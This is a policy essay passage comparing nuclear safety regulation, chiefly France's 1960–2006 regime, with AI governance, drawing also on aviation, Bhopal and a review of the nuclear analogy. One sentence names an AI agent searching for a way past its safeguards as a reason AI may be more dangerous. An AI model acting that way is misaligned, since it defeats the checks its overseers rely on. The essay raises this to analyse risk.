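France is the obvious country to examine. *Supplely regulating nuclear risks* (Mangeon and Pallez, 2018) uses about 300 documents, most of them from archives, to reconstruct how France regulated nuclear safety from 1960 to 1985. Apart from a 1963 decree, France had no nuclear safety laws or regulations until the 1970s. The regulator it set up in 1973 had a small staff and little technical expertise. The regulator, its expert advisers and EDF, the state company that ran the nuclear power stations, all came under the Ministry of Industry, which was trying to speed up construction.

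In France, engineers who had often studied at the same schools settled safety questions in private, a method that foreign observers called "French cooking". Before the turn of the century, Parliament had no say in how the industry was organised. Georges Vendryes, who had represented France on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in 1986 that "a very restricted group of personalities" had taken the big decisions for forty years. *Nuclear Power*, by the critical group Global Chance, quotes him.

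An exchange of letters shows how the arrangement worked. In July 1977 the ministry wrote to EDF that the chance of a reactor causing unacceptable consequences should be no more than one in a million per year. EDF replied in October that this was not well founded and "in any case, premature". The following March the ministry wrote that its figures were only orders of magnitude. The letters were not legally binding, and the public did not see them.

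France also built quickly. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government committed to a large programme of light-water reactors, and EDF ordered 16 in 1974. According to Chalmers, in *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, the number of reactors in commercial operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. Each took about six years to build, compared with ten in the United States.

No accident like Chernobyl or even Three Mile Island followed. The worst French accidents happened at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux on the Loire, in two gas-cooled reactors of an older type. According to a history ASN published when it was the French regulator, a loading error on 17 October 1969 stopped carbon dioxide from flowing properly past some of the fuel. Five fuel elements containing about 50 kg of uranium melted, and the reactor shut down automatically when radioactivity rose. Two elements melted in the second reactor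 in March 1980. IRSN (2015), the state's technical safety institute, rates both accidents level 4 on the seven-level international scale, meaning they posed no major radiological risk outside the site.

State promotion, secrecy, a weak regulator and rapid building are therefore not enough to guarantee a major accident. The French record is weaker evidence against the claim that they make one more likely. French reactors have accumulated about 2,500 reactor-years of operation. At the worldwide rate of three major core-melt accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of France having none is 69 per cent. If French institutions had doubled that rate, the chance would still be 47 per cent. Global Chance also reproduces a list of 18 significant near misses and precursor events in France between 1986 and 2006.

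The French also had advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. They bought a Westinghouse design whose physics tends to limit a rise in power, and they put the reactors inside containment buildings. EDF and the safety authorities agreed to apply American rules to the first plants, at Fessenheim and Bugey, and Fessenheim was modeled on the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. France was secretive at home, but it benefited from rules that Americans had argued over in public. An AI developer working in secret can copy other companies' methods, but there is no comparably settled set of safety rules for it to adopt.

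Having one operator and a few standard designs helped as well, because EDF could apply a lesson at every plant without going through a manufacturer. But similar plants can share a fault. In 2022 French reactors produced 282 terawatt-hours, compared with a ten-year average of 395, partly because EDF was investigating and repairing corrosion first found at one reactor (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*).

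Saarinen could fairly answer that France lacked the fourth feature, concealment of a known fault, since French officials are not known to have hidden one as dangerous as the RBMK's. But this answer changes the thesis, because it implies that concealing a known fault matters much more than promotion, general secrecy or speed.

The French eventually gave up much of the old system. They separated the expert institute from the atomic energy commission in 2002, and a 2006 law created an independent regulator and required more openness. By then, 56 of the 58 reactors that EDF was running in 2016 had begun construction at least twenty years earlier. EDF's chairman welcomed the new regulator as good for nuclear power's growth.

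### What aviation and chemicals would add

Critics of the nuclear analogy often suggest other industries for comparison. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, among others, and several of the works on domestic regulation that Hatz reviews already combine nuclear power with such cases. Aviation and chemicals would be especially useful for testing Saarinen's thesis because they could provide the evidence that nuclear power lacks.

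Aviation has had thousands of accidents, so researchers can measure whether a new rule or a change of regulator made flying safer. It is also a counterexample to the idea that a dual mandate leads to poor safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it from 1958 until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. The fatal accident rate fell greatly over that period. Crashes were public and fairly frequent, investigators published their causes, and frightened passengers could choose not to fly. These conditions may have affected safety more than the agency's mandate did.

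AI resembles aviation in its common, visible errors, but for rare catastrophes it is closer to nuclear power.

The chemical industry can show whether the four features are necessary for a catastrophe. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It was not part of a race between states, and chemists understood the leaked gas, methyl isocyanate, so neither geopolitical acceleration nor a mysterious technology is necessary. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia. Comparing the two plants holds the parent company and the chemical roughly constant while staffing, maintenance and regulation vary, which is close to the comparison an institutional theory needs. However, the West Virginia plant also had a leak, in 1985, which was smaller and involved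 a different chemical.

After Bhopal, the American chemical industry also tried self-regulation, through a programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had been reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Unlike INPO, the programme then had no real penalties for members that fell short. This is a bad sign for AI companies' voluntary commitments, although reducing pollution is a different problem from preventing rare disasters.

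### Which way the differences push

The differences between nuclear technology and AI weaken the comparison to varying degrees, though critics often list them as if they all counted equally. Some differences are reasons to think AI is more dangerous than nuclear power, some are reasons to think it is less dangerous, and several are both.

A reactor's fuel is heavy, radioactive and hard to steal, whereas anyone can copy a published model, which makes misuse much harder to control. Copying also makes research easier, because a developer can run a dangerous test on a model a thousand times, while melting down that many reactors would be far too expensive. Training a frontier model still requires physical chips, which governments can try to track. AI Frontiers argues that tracking is unlikely to work for long, because smugglers have already got advanced chips into China and better algorithms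 reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

A power reactor has one use, making electricity, so its regulator can study a limited set of accidents. A hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory may all use the same general-purpose model, and no single agency understands all three. But many uses already have their own regulator, and most could not cause nearly as much damage as a burst reactor. The range of uses also makes a general ban or delay more disruptive, since it would hold back the harmless ones too.

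The nuclear record gives little reason to think that state or private ownership decides the outcome by itself. The Soviet and French states both owned their reactors and kept the public out of the decisions, with very different results. Competition pushes private AI companies to move faster, but it also makes faults harder to hide than they were in the Soviet Union.

By 1957 nuclear engineers broadly agreed about what a large accident would release, though they could only guess how likely one was. AI specialists disagree about what kind of disaster to expect and whether to expect one at all. This disagreement makes it easier for companies to dismiss warnings and harder for legislatures to pass laws. It could also mean the danger is smaller than many people fear.

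In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that people exaggerate how certain things looked in the early nuclear age. She writes that nuclear energy's prospects seemed as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's do to policymakers today. The founders took more than a decade after the war to create an international authority. If governments waited for agreement about AI's hazards before regulating it, they would therefore be setting a stricter condition than they applied to nuclear technology.

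Unlike uranium, an AI agent may search for a way past its safeguards. This is a strong reason to expect greater danger from AI, but nuclear accidents are of little help in judging how much greater. An AI agent can also improve safety, for instance by monitoring other agents around the clock, provided its developer has good reason to trust it.

### Hatz's review and the critics of the analogy

Hatz argues that many of these differences matter less than critics think. She found her 43 works by searching academic databases and the web, and her main conclusion is that their authors use the analogy for several purposes that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike:

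- They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, which can help describe a rivalry over AI even where the rivalry works differently.
- They look for warnings about what fails. One of them, Ord, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that an AI project can't count on secrecy to give it time for safety work.
- They use old proposals to make bold ideas respectable. After the Baruch Plan, for example, international control of AI is at least not unthinkable.

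She is right about the concepts and the bold proposals. A concept can be useful without predicting anything, and a proposal needs its own defence wherever it came from. But someone who warns that secrets will leak from an AI project because they leaked from Los Alamos is making a prediction, and it holds only if the two projects share whatever caused the leaks. Hatz replies that a difference can be instructive too, for example when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but showing this requires the same knowledge of causes.

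Her selection criteria also favour the analogy. She left out works that did not make recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory. An author who briefly concluded that nuclear history has nothing to teach would probably not have been among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it.

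None of the three purposes covers a causal claim like Saarinen's. The comparison can show that institutions will produce catastrophe in AI as they did in nuclear power only if the two industries share the features that caused it in nuclear power.

Critics of the analogy mostly have nuclear weapons in mind. This table separates their objections by what they count against:

| Objection | Against AI treaties modelled on weapons control | Against safety rules modelled on nuclear power |
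|---|---|---|
| AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium (AI Frontiers) | Strong | Weak, because a regulator can inspect a company directly |
| Even an old bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI's value grows by degrees (AI Frontiers) | Strong | Irrelevant |
| Nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use, and AI does not (Klyman and Piliero) | Fairly strong | Mostly irrelevant to accidents |
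| Nobody can control a model after its open release (Klyman and Piliero) | Strong | Strong |
| AI has many uses (AI Frontiers) | Strong | Fairly strong, because no one set of rules fits them all |

Röhrlich disputes the third objection on historical grounds. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay. Governments settled that line by negotiation, and it looks clear now partly because people spent decades working it out.

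*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, predicts that AI will disrupt many systems in uncertain, spreading ways, and so proposes comparing it to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. This too is an argument about which weapons comparison to use, and it does not affect the comparison with nuclear power.

Gibbons criticises the weapons analogy but finds one part of it helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly make an enormously consequential decision about releasing a model. She notes that the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse the model. In nuclear power, by contrast, the head of an electricity company has never had the authority to start up a new reactor without a licence.
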